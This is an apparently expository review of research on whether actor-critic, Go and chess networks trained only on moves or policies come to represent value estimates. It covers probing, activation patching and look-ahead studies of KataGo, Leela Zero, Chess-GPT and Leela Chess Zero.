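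DAAC is still in use, for example in *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026), but its policy network is poorly suited to testing whether evaluations arise by themselves, because DAAC explicitly trains it to represent the advantage. *DNA* (2022) has the same problem because it keeps two networks but trains the policy network to reproduce the value network's estimates.

### What separate actors keep and discard

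Garcin and colleagues provide a cleaner test. They trained PPO agents on Procgen with fully separate networks and gave the policy network no additional task. These agents did better than agents with a shared trunk, even one with four times as many parameters, so a policy can learn these games without value gradients. The result may differ from Cobbe's because Garcin's team trained the value network for nine passes over each batch of experience and the policy network for only one.

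The researchers then measured the mutual information between each network's activations and four other quantities. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For value, they used the discounted rewards the agent went on to collect, so the labels did not depend on the critic's accuracy. The table shows how much information the separate networks held compared with a shared trunk.

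| What the activations carry information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Rewards still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of these changes fit the two networks' different jobs. In the assembly-line example, a policy could reduce every situation to "accept" or "reject", which reveals the chosen action but almost nothing about the next part. But the critic has to track how the episode is unfolding. Garcin and colleagues found similar specialisation with other training methods and in simulated robot-control tasks with distracting videos in the background.

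The rise in the actor's information about future rewards is more surprising, because that network was not trained with a value loss. The researchers considered two explanations. The critic's influence on the updates might lead the policy into situations whose images contain more information about value, or it might train the actor to extract that information better. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers divided the value information in the activations by the value information available in the images.

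The separate actor kept about 90 per cent of the available information, compared with 89 per cent for the shared trunk. The images contained more information about value after separation. These results favour the first explanation, that the critic changed what the agent encountered.

The actor was also selective, keeping only 52 per cent of the available information about the level's identity, compared with 65 per cent for the shared trunk and 88 per cent for the separate critic. It would therefore be wrong to say that policies trained apart from a critic discard value information in general.

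But mutual information, like a probe's accuracy, can come from facts that only predict reward, such as the position of a nearby goal. Garcin and colleagues do not report a comparison with an untrained network. Their estimator also sometimes understates how much information images contain, which would inflate the percentages. The measurements support the claim that value can be read from the actor, but they don't show that the actor uses it.

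### Whether acting requires value

In Garcin and colleagues' experiments with additional training tasks, reducing the value information in an actor did not usually make it play worse, which is some evidence against the idea that policies need to represent value. When they trained actors to predict how the environment changes, the share of value information fell from 90 to 63 per cent in PPO, and performance did not improve. In DCPG, a variant of phasic policy gradient that does train the actor on value, it fell from 92 to 81 per cent, and performance tended to improve.

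MICo, a training task that arranges activations according to differences in value, raised the share in PPO actors from 90 to 99 per cent but generally made agents worse. It also increased the actor's information about which level it was in, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of value.

Raileanu and Fergus more deliberately removed information closely related to value. They extended DAAC by training the policy network so that it was hard to tell from its activations which of two moments in an episode came first. In Ninja, the only reward comes at the end, so value rises as the agent progresses, and hiding progress should hide much of the value. The average score on new Procgen levels was 164 per cent of PPO's with this change and 162 per cent without it, well within the variation between runs. This information apparently contributed little to the policies' performance.

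Training on value can still help a policy. Phasic policy gradient, for instance, outperforms ordinary PPO. Garcin and colleagues found that this kind of training helped only when each batch was large and varied. They suggest that the policy benefits from learning features that hold across levels, and that whether those features concern value matters less.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park et al., 2026) gives a simple example in which estimating value and choosing the best action require different information. An agent on a number line must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The value of its position depends only on the distance to the goal, while the best action depends only on the direction. If the agent knows only that the goal is to the right, it can act perfectly without knowing the value. Knowing only that the goal is five steps away would give it the exact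 value, but not whether to move left or right.

Hyeon and colleagues tested the same idea in a four-by-four grid where an agent moves coloured cubes to target squares. The grid is small enough to calculate the best actions and values exactly. They gave policies different summaries of the goal. Policies given only directions tended to succeed, even without distances. Those given only the exact value of the current situation did badly, because many goals with the same value require different actions.

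The researchers also compared learned summaries in larger simulated robot tasks. The agents combined a high-level policy, which sets intermediate goals, with a low-level policy, which chooses the movements to reach them. In one task with camera images, the whole agent succeeded 5 per cent of the time with a goal summary trained to predict value, and 53 per cent with one trained to predict actions.

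A policy's memory may also lack value information if the value loss does not train it. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone with a camera to catch another drone. Their critic takes the policy's memory as input, but they block the value loss from changing that memory, so only the policy's objective shapes what it stores.

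Louette and colleagues point out that this memory alone does not determine the expected return. Suppose the target has disappeared behind a wall and may be one metre away or four. If the pursuer's camera images have been the same in both cases, its memory will be the same too. It will choose its next action in the same way, but its chance of catching the target within the ten-second limit will differ. The critic therefore also receives the true positions of both drones, which the policy never receives.

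## Go and chess networks trained only to predict moves

Behaviour cloning can teach a network a board game using only recorded moves from a strong player or a chess engine. The network doesn't need a value head for this, but estimating who is ahead should still help it predict some of the moves.

### A Go network that mapped territory

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture stones by surrounding them. At the end, each player scores points for the area they control, White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

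In late 2017, the programmer who later created KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs, trained a small network solely to predict the next move in human games. Although the network never learned from scores or results, it developed one feature that was active in areas controlled by the player to move and another in areas controlled by the opponent.

The programmer found these features while testing a more direct way to send information across the board. Each of the network's filters covered a small neighbourhood, so information about one corner took many layers to reach another. The programmer added a side branch to the policy head that computed 16 maps of the board, reduced each map to its maximum, average and spread, and fed these numbers into the scores for moves everywhere. Most of the maps made sense to a Go player when drawn for various positions. For example, four of them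 highlighted areas where a move was urgent, and several distinguished the opening from the endgame.

The two territory maps are enough to estimate the score roughly. Suppose each map were 1 at the points its player controls and 0 elsewhere, and the maps averaged 0.50 for the player to move and 0.45 for the opponent. The player to move would lead by 0.05 × 361, or about 18 points. The policy head could compute this difference in one step, because it takes a sum of the pooled numbers with learned weights. The programmer presumed that the network used the lead to choose between risky and safe moves.

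That remains a guess, because the programmer judged the maps by eye and did not report how well they predicted results or what an untrained network's maps looked like. Removing the whole branch from a later network made its move predictions worse, but this also removed all the other maps in the branch.

The territory maps could also help the network predict moves without serving as an evaluation. Knowing where settled territory lies is useful because strong players rarely play inside it, but this is unlikely to be why the maps feed the branch, since the pooling discards location. The network could more plausibly use the maps to tell how far the game has progressed. The sum of their two averages shows how much of the board is settled, while the difference shows who is ahead. An experimenter could raise one map and lower the other by the same amount, which would change the lead but not the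 apparent stage of the game. If the network then played more safely when the edit put it ahead, that would be good evidence that it uses an evaluation.

The programmer later suggested that the territory feature helps explain why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from combining its policy and value networks. Move prediction alone can produce the main ingredient of a basic value estimate. The programmer's later networks had value heads, so they can't show how much more of a value estimate move prediction alone would have produced.

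### Terms from Go commentary

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) made a more systematic comparison. They collected about 9,500 Go games in which volunteers had commented on the moves to help weaker players. They trained linear probes on a network's activations to predict whether the comment on a position contained a particular Go term.

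One network learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played like a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, is a reimplementation of AlphaZero. It was much stronger than the first, and its trunk was trained partly with a value loss. The table gives the chance that a probe ranks a position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Term in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
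|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence (the long-range effect of stones) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Alive (safe from capture) | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Territory | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Point (a place on the board, or the score) | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The two networks' scores were very similar across the 30 terms, with a correlation of 0.97. Probes did significantly worse on an untrained copy of the imitation network, and ordinary words were generally harder to predict than Go terms. Training to predict moves therefore seems to produce most of the concepts that probes could find in the value-trained network. ELF OpenGo's slightly higher scores may not come from its value loss, since it was also a stronger player and received part of the game's history as input.

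None of these probes measures value. A commentator may mention territory no matter which player has more, and often leaves out what both players can already see. Tomlin and colleagues also did not test whether either network uses the information to choose moves.

### Ladders and Leela Zero

Predicting expert moves can also fail to teach things that matter for evaluation. In a Go ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group on every turn, and the defender extends it by one point each time to avoid capture. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge and the group is captured. If another of the defender's stones lies in the group's path, the group escapes. A player who starts a ladder needs to know in advance how it will end.

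KataGo's creator found that a network with only three or four blocks of layers could learn to label ladders that ran for about ten points. Networks trained on human moves did not learn to read long ladders, even with extra layers designed to carry information along diagonals. When the programmer gave the network the answer as an input, it mostly handled ladders well, but it still sometimes tried to run from a ladder that worked. This is probably because strong players rarely start a ladder that fails or try to escape one that works, so their games contain few positions in which reading the ladder would improve the prediction.

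Leela Zero, an open-source replica of AlphaGo Zero, reads simple ladders. Its policy and value heads share a trunk of 40 blocks, so a value loss trained all the layers described below. In 2023, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built 50 pairs of ladder positions that differed only in whether a stone blocked the ladder's path. The policy typically gave the move continuing the ladder a probability of about 40 per cent when the path was clear and 3 per cent when it was blocked.

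The researcher then used activation patching, copying activations from the blocked position into the network's run on the clear position. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a map of the board. Copying one channel in the first five layers produced 80 per cent of the full change in log-probability, enough to cut the probability of continuing from about 40 per cent to about 6 per cent. Copying the next most important channel produced 16 per cent of the full change.

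This channel strongly affects the policy, but it doesn't evaluate ladders. When the researcher moved a stone so that no ladder remained, the channel's activations hardly changed. It seems to detect a stone in a certain direction, leaving other parts of the network to determine whether that stone matters. Leela Zero appears to have similar channels for ladders running in the other directions. The policy thus depends on a feature of the current board that happens to determine how a long sequence of moves would end.

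Value information was easier to locate in Leela Zero because the researcher could trace the value head's weights backwards. The researcher found that the head merges the trunk's 256 channels into one map of the board, then gets evidence for winning and for losing from two checkerboard patterns on that map, offset by one column.

Leela Zero's better reading of ladders could come from its training data rather than its value loss. It learned from its own games and from moves that a search had chosen, so its training could include the failed ladders that experts avoid. KataGo's creator expected reinforcement learning to help for this reason.

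### Three ways to train a chess network

Chess provides a more direct comparison between learning moves and learning values. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from 10 million Lichess games. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning from each position and after each legal move, and to identify the best move. They then trained separate transformers to predict each of these three targets.

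Only the network trained on best moves is policy-only, because every layer of the other two was trained with a value loss. The table compares versions with 9 million parameters and sets the policy-only network's Elo rating to zero.

| Training target | How the program chooses a move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | Rates every legal move and plays the highest | +492 | +252 |
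| State values | Rates the position after every legal move and plays the worst for the opponent | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | Plays the most probable move | 0 | 0 |

The first comparison favours the network trained on action values, because a position with 30 legal moves provides 30 action values to train on but only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each network 40 million examples, the two value-trained networks were about equally strong. Both were still about 250 Elo points ahead of the move-only network, enough to score roughly 80% against it.

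The move-only network may still have an evaluation despite this gap, which Ruoss and colleagues attribute mainly to the labels. A best-move label is the same whether the move wins easily or merely delays defeat, and whether the second-best move is almost as good or a blunder. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but did not test this.

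The programs also use different amounts of computation, because the move-only network runs once per turn while each value-trained network runs once for every legal move. For the state-value network, the game software works out the position that each move leads to, so the program looks one move ahead outside the network. This lookahead could improve its play even if the move-only network contained equally good evaluations.

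### What playing strength can reveal

A network whose policy output chooses weak moves may still evaluate positions well in the layers below. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero had a rating of 1,777 when it used its policy output alone, and 1,992 when it used its value output to compare the positions after each legal move. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 56 to 82 per cent. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, showed a similar pattern. AlphaZero's policy and value heads share a trunk, so the trunk held information about value that the policy head either could not use or used less effectively.

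Strong moves don't show that a network evaluates positions either, since choosing a move only requires comparing moves. Good play in new positions rules out simple memorisation, and in Ruoss and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. But the network could still choose moves by recognising many smaller patterns, or by working out a forced sequence without assigning it a value.

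The move probabilities of such a network are also a poor guide to action values. A soft-optimal policy's probabilities reveal each action's advantage, but a network trained on best moves learns how likely each move is to be Stockfish's first choice. Suppose three moves have winning chances of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.05. If the network can predict Stockfish's choice almost perfectly, it should give both the second and third moves a probability near zero, even though the second is excellent and the third is losing.

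The networks' rankings of all legal moves fit this explanation. Ruoss and colleagues measured how well each network's ranking correlated with Stockfish's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The move-only network scored 0.12, the state-value network 0.22, and the action-value network 0.26, although the action-value network had more training data.

Accurate values do not always make a program play well. The action-value network learned to rate every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. So in overwhelmingly winning positions, the program sometimes switched between winning plans and drew the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rated all five as almost certain to win.

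Later chess networks often combine policy and value training. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on chess without search, describes a network whose policy and value heads share a trunk. Networks that imitate human players can also have a value head. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes one that learns from human games to predict both the next move and the expected result if play continues as humans would play. A network described as "searchless" or "trained on human games" is therefore not necessarily policy-only.

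### Board and skill in Chess-GPT

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes two small language models, known as Chess-GPT, trained on 16 million Lichess games. Each game was a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned only to predict the next character, without a value loss. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent against Stockfish's weakest setting.

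The transcript doesn't show the board, so a model has to infer where the pieces are. Linear probes on the larger model correctly identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 74.7 per cent for an untrained copy.

Karvonen then tested whether the model used this information. He found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, without changing the transcript. This edit raised the share of the model's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 41 to 92 per cent. It also blurred the model's representation of some other pieces, but it clearly changed the moves in the intended way.

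The model also represented how good the players were, which helps to predict their moves. A probe distinguished players rated below 1,550 from those above 2,050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the model. Karvonen computed a skill direction by subtracting the average activations in low-rated games from those in high-rated games, and used it to steer the model.

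| Larger model's score against Stockfish | Unedited | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal games | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Games starting with 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Editing the model to add skill helped most after a random opening. Random openings resemble weak play, and the skill probe classed 99.4 per cent of these games as low-skilled. The unedited model probably continued them with the weak moves it had learned to predict.

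This edit makes the model win more often, but skill differs from value because the skill direction affects what sort of move comes next, while a value estimate predicts how the game will end. If one of two masters loses a queen for nothing, their chances of winning change greatly, though both are still masters. Skill could contribute to a value estimate, since a player rated 400 points above the opponent is favored by about ten to one. But to evaluate a game in progress, the model would have to compare the two players' skill and combine the result with the position, and Karvonen did not test whether it does.

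*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), a later study of chess language models, also examines the board, using linear probes to read the position from a model's final layer. Some of these probes are trained together with the model. Joint training can shape the model's layers much as a value head does, so a board representation found by a jointly trained probe may not come from move prediction alone.

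### Positions unlike the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a move-only network on positions excluded from its training data. They trained the network, which has 270 million parameters, on the best-move labels from Ruoss and colleagues after removing every position that can only arise after a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens.

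| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with excluded sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had evidently learned rules that apply to unfamiliar boards. Its choice of moves generalized less well, but the figure for shuffled starting positions understates its play because many opening moves are good. It picked one of Stockfish's top five moves 66 per cent of the time.

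In complete games, the network came third out of six against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It fell to fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, and to last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing them all.

These results do not show whether the network evaluates positions. An evaluation learned from ordinary chess would also be unreliable in Horde, which has a different aim. Training on value does not guarantee success in Chess960, where the starting pieces are shuffled. The small action-value network of Ruoss and colleagues dropped from a Lichess rating of 2,054 in ordinary chess to 1,539 in Chess960. The move-only network of Mészáros and colleagues had similar Lichess ratings in the two games, 1,550 and 1,571. The two networks faced different opponents, so their ratings aren't directly comparable, and neither result distinguishes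 a network that evaluates positions from one that only recognises good moves.

### Drawing the next move

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned an image-editing model on up to three million chess puzzles. Given a picture of the board, the model colours the best move's starting square blue and its destination red. The fine-tuning used no value loss.

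The model found the best move in 56 per cent of new puzzles, while copying the move from the most similar training position worked in 19 per cent. It solved 46 per cent of puzzles that required a sacrifice. In one, it passed up a free rook and gave up its queen twice to force checkmate. A policy that chose moves only to gain material would have taken the rook.

The researchers also changed single pieces so that a different move became best. The model found the new best move 40 per cent of the time and still chose the old one 35 per cent of the time. It therefore responded to small but important changes, but far from reliably.

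A diffusion model creates a picture by removing noise in steps. After the first step, the picture shows several candidate moves, with stronger colours for more probable moves. Choosing the move with the strongest colours at this point raised accuracy to 62.5 per cent. In a separate analysis, the researchers drew each legal move onto the board and measured how well the model could remove noise from the picture. Ranking the moves by this measure agreed with Stockfish's ranking.

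This ranking compares moves within one position, so it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish winning positions from losing ones. Puzzles also provide little training signal for that distinction. In most of them, the player to move can reach checkmate or a decisive gain, so the state value is usually high.

Razlighi and colleagues also found that a network trained only to predict the next move can fail to look far ahead. They built a pathfinding task with two corridors, identical except for a wall some distance down one. A model trained to draw only the first step did not account for the wall if it was more than two cells away. With the same amount of training, a model trained to draw the whole route accounted for walls up to twelve cells away. In chess, a video model trained on whole solutions chose the correct first move in 24.6 per cent of puzzles, against 21.4 per cent for one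 trained on first moves alone. As with ladders in Go, a network may be able to represent distant consequences but not learn to, because next-move prediction trains this too weakly.

### The missing chess probe

No published experiment appears to have probed a move-only chess network for an estimate of its winning chances. In the closest comparison, from 2021, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to look for human chess concepts and Stockfish's evaluation scores in AlphaZero's network, but the layers they studied had been trained with a value loss.

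The data and network needed for a direct test already exist. Ruoss and colleagues released winning chances for the positions in their dataset, and Mészáros and colleagues released a network trained only on best moves from the same source. A researcher could train a linear probe to predict the winning chances from that network's activations, then test it on games from a different month. The usual baselines would be a material count and an untrained copy of the network.

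Positions involving sacrifices would be a harder test for the probe. If it still succeeded, the researcher could edit the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the network began to choose safer or riskier moves. If it did, that would be evidence that the network uses the estimate. No experiment on a chess network trained only to predict moves has yet provided such evidence.

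## Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero's policy

The most detailed evidence that a chess network looks ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which is a different system from the Go program Leela Zero. Researchers have mainly studied Leela's policy output without the tree search that normally goes with it. However, Leela's policy and value heads share a trunk, and a value loss trained every layer of that trunk, so Leela is not a policy-only network.

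The policy's training targets also came from search, as in AlphaGo Zero. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that this search favours moves leading to positions with better predicted outcomes. The targets therefore already reflect evaluations of later positions. Jenner and colleagues add that the version they studied learned from searches by an earlier network. That version therefore had to reproduce in one forward pass what those searches had found by looking ahead.

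### A separate representation for each square

This version has 15 transformer layers, numbered 0 to 14, and 109 million parameters. It plays well without search. A bot that used only the policy output of a slightly smaller version reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each token of text. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head calculates a weight that determines how much information one square receives from the other, so each head calculates 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

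The policy head computes a move's score from the final activations of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

A network can find many good chess moves by recognising familiar patterns, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where this was unlikely to be enough. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. They count each player's turn as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

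To remove easy puzzles, they used a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent when it received the position in which the move was due.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was predictable.

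About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained. The second condition is needed because a researcher has to know which future move to look for, and when Leela fails a puzzle, it may be following any of many wrong lines.

The selection limits how far the results apply, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their puzzles also contain an unusual number of sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece the solver has offered. Most of the effects described below were weaker in the other puzzles. But the researchers did not use Leela's activations to select puzzles, so the selection did not determine where in the network they would find an effect.

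Activation patching also requires an altered version of each position. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept alterations that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but barely reduced the weak network's. They discarded any that made the position much better for the solver according to Leela's value head, since these usually created a different winning move. Of the rest, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

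### One puzzle through three tests

In the puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as their main example, Black's king is on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. White's queen covers g8, so Black has to capture the knight with the h7 pawn. This opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate.

The altered version differs on h6. Anything standing there blocks the rook's path from h4 to the king, so the sacrifice no longer works.

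The first test used activation patching on one square in one layer at a time. In early layers, h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In late layers, the most important square was g6, where the policy head reads the score for the knight move. In the middle layers, h4 became important. The contents of h4 are the same on both boards, so earlier layers must have brought information about h6 there, and the choice of the knight move depended on it.

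The same pattern appeared across all the puzzles. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are log(p/(1 − p)), so a fall of 1.88 would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

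The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or the network may rate the first move just as highly without information about the opponent's best reply.

In the second test, the researchers looked for the route that information takes from h4 to g6. They patched each attention head separately, and one head in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that weight alone to zero cut the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 is equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

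Removing just one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights in a forward pass can have a large effect, but it did so only in a minority of puzzles. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, removing the other 4,095 weights in the same attention head had more effect than removing this one.

Other heads seem to help compute which moves a piece could make after a future move. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the 360 heads have weights that match the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would land there. They kept the connection to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles.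 Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

The third test is a probe modelled on the layer 12 head. For a first move that lands on square t, it gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U hᵧ) · (V hₜ) + c

Here hᵧ and hₜ are the activations on the two squares, and the probe learns U, V and c. In the example, the probe receives g6 as the first move's target and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts the piece's starting square, d4.

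The researchers trained the probes on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe identified the third move's target square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Sandmann and colleagues reran the analysis on 23,601 puzzles that met the same criteria and reported 90 per cent accuracy. They also found signs of look-ahead in puzzles where the network's middle layers favour the solution but its final output favours another move.

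The probe might still compute the third move itself from simpler facts that a trained network probably represents, such as which pieces attack and defend each square. The patching results make this less of a concern because they show that Leela's choice of move depends on the activations of the square the probe identifies.

### Longer lines and rival lines

The third move comes only two turns after the first, which is shallow for a chess program. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the solver's fourth, after three replies by the opponent.

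The further ahead a move was, the less accurately probes could predict its target square. For the seventh move, they did only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. Patching that move's target square had a small effect in most of the puzzle groups Cruz tested. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice belongs to group 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In a line of type 11223, the piece the solver moves on the third move is captured as well, and the fifth move lands on a third square. The layer 12 head tended to carry information back from a future move when the two moves before it had landed on the same square. It did this for the third and fifth moves, and to some extent for the seventh. The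 network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances instead of learning a separate one for each.

The mechanism does not cover every kind of position. The layer 12 head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines. In three-move puzzles where each move landed on a different square, no single head had a strong effect. A few groups of longer puzzles also did not fit the pattern.

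A network could look ahead along a single line, however long, without comparing it with another. It could follow the most promising continuation and choose some safe alternative if that continuation turned out badly. Jenner and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their work, since they tested only the best line in each puzzle.

Cruz therefore looked for positions where Leela split its probability between two first moves, A and B. Each move needed a probability of at least 30 per cent and a predictable continuation, and the two lines had to use different squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified, and Cruz reports results for groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

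Patching the target square of B's follow-up move often made Leela more likely to play A, and patching the target square of A's follow-up often made it more likely to play B. Both follow-ups therefore seem to influence the choice, which is reasonable evidence that the network processes two lines in the same forward pass.

This result is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines internally. The move probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. If A and B start at 50 per cent each and patching lowers B's score by 0.5, A rises to 62 per cent even if the network used no information about B to calculate A's score. Each line could affect only the score of its own first move, and the moves could be compared only at the output.

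That would still be a minimal kind of search, and the scores would be evaluations in a limited sense. They would rank the two lines, but like the probabilities of a soft-optimal policy, they would not show whether the player was winning.

### A closer look at a stronger network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a later and stronger Leela network with 15 layers of 32 attention heads each. Like the earlier version, it learned by AlphaZero's method and predicts value as well as moves.

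BT4 solves many long puzzles without search:

| Checkmate in | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

These figures count only the solver's moves, so mate in five is nine moves by Jenner's count, which includes the opponent's replies. The figures don't measure how far ahead the network looks internally, because it only has to choose the next move in each forward pass.

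Individual activations in such a network are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many different things. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a simpler substitute for every attention and feed-forward module. Each substitute has 16,384 features, but only 30 can be active on any square, which tends to give each feature a clearer meaning. The substitutes are approximations, and the least accurate one explains somewhat more than 60 per cent of the variance in the original module's output.

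The researchers tested what a feature does by subtracting its contribution from BT4's activations and measuring how a move's probability and later features changed. They used the most influential features and the effects between them to map how the network arrives at a move.

They drew such a map for the knight sacrifice on g6. It included a group of features on h4 that represent attacks by the rook, and a last-layer feature that helped carry this information to g6. The route resembles the one that Jenner and colleagues found in an older network using different methods. However, this is one example, and the researchers labeled the features by hand.

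In another position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 does not defend the pawn. BT4 gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 per cent and another move 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues then changed individual features.

| Change to the network | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
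| Stop three features from carrying the bishop's influence to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of those three features | 0.7% |
| Copy to h7 the feature for squares that Black's rook defends | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

Changing the bishop and rook features had the effects a chess player would expect. The last result is odd, because the g2 pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network gave too much weight to defence. These features all describe pieces on the current board, so the case shows in detail how BT4 uses attack and defence to choose a move, but it isn't an example of look-ahead.

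The researchers also compared the features behind BT4's two preferred moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and calculated the share of the combined set that was common to both. The average was 7 per cent, whereas for random sets of features it would be 0.17 per cent. The share was 1.6 per cent when BT4 strongly preferred one move and 8.4 per cent when its preference was slight.

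Features behind the same move also influenced one another far more than features behind different moves. When BT4 scored one move much higher than another, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1 per cent on average, and those for the other move by 1.8 per cent. These results suggest that the network scores different moves largely independently until the output. The policy head's design encourages this separation, because it computes each move's score from that move's start and end squares.

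### Look-ahead or a pattern that spans several moves?

Leela might have learned to make the knight sacrifice by recognizing a pattern, without working through the line. It could have learned that the move to g6 wins if the king is on h8, the queen covers g8, a rook can reach h4 and nothing can interrupt the check. A network that applied this rule would need information about h4, so patching h4 would also make the sacrifice less likely. The experiments show that information about a future move's square affects the present choice, but not how the network obtained that information.

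*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), an online critique, disputes that Leela searches. In a discussion of the critique, a defender of the look-ahead results wrote that they had avoided absolute claims about how much of Leela's play is pattern recognition and had argued only that the network contains a particular structure. Cruz likewise acknowledges that the results cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

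The difference between matching patterns and looking ahead may be one of degree. A pattern could apply only to these exact squares, or also to their mirror image, or to any capture that the h7 pawn cannot safely answer. At the general end, a rule about future moves is hard to distinguish from look-ahead. The attention results put Leela some way towards that end, because the same few heads matter in thousands of different positions and, in Cruz's tests, at different points in a line.

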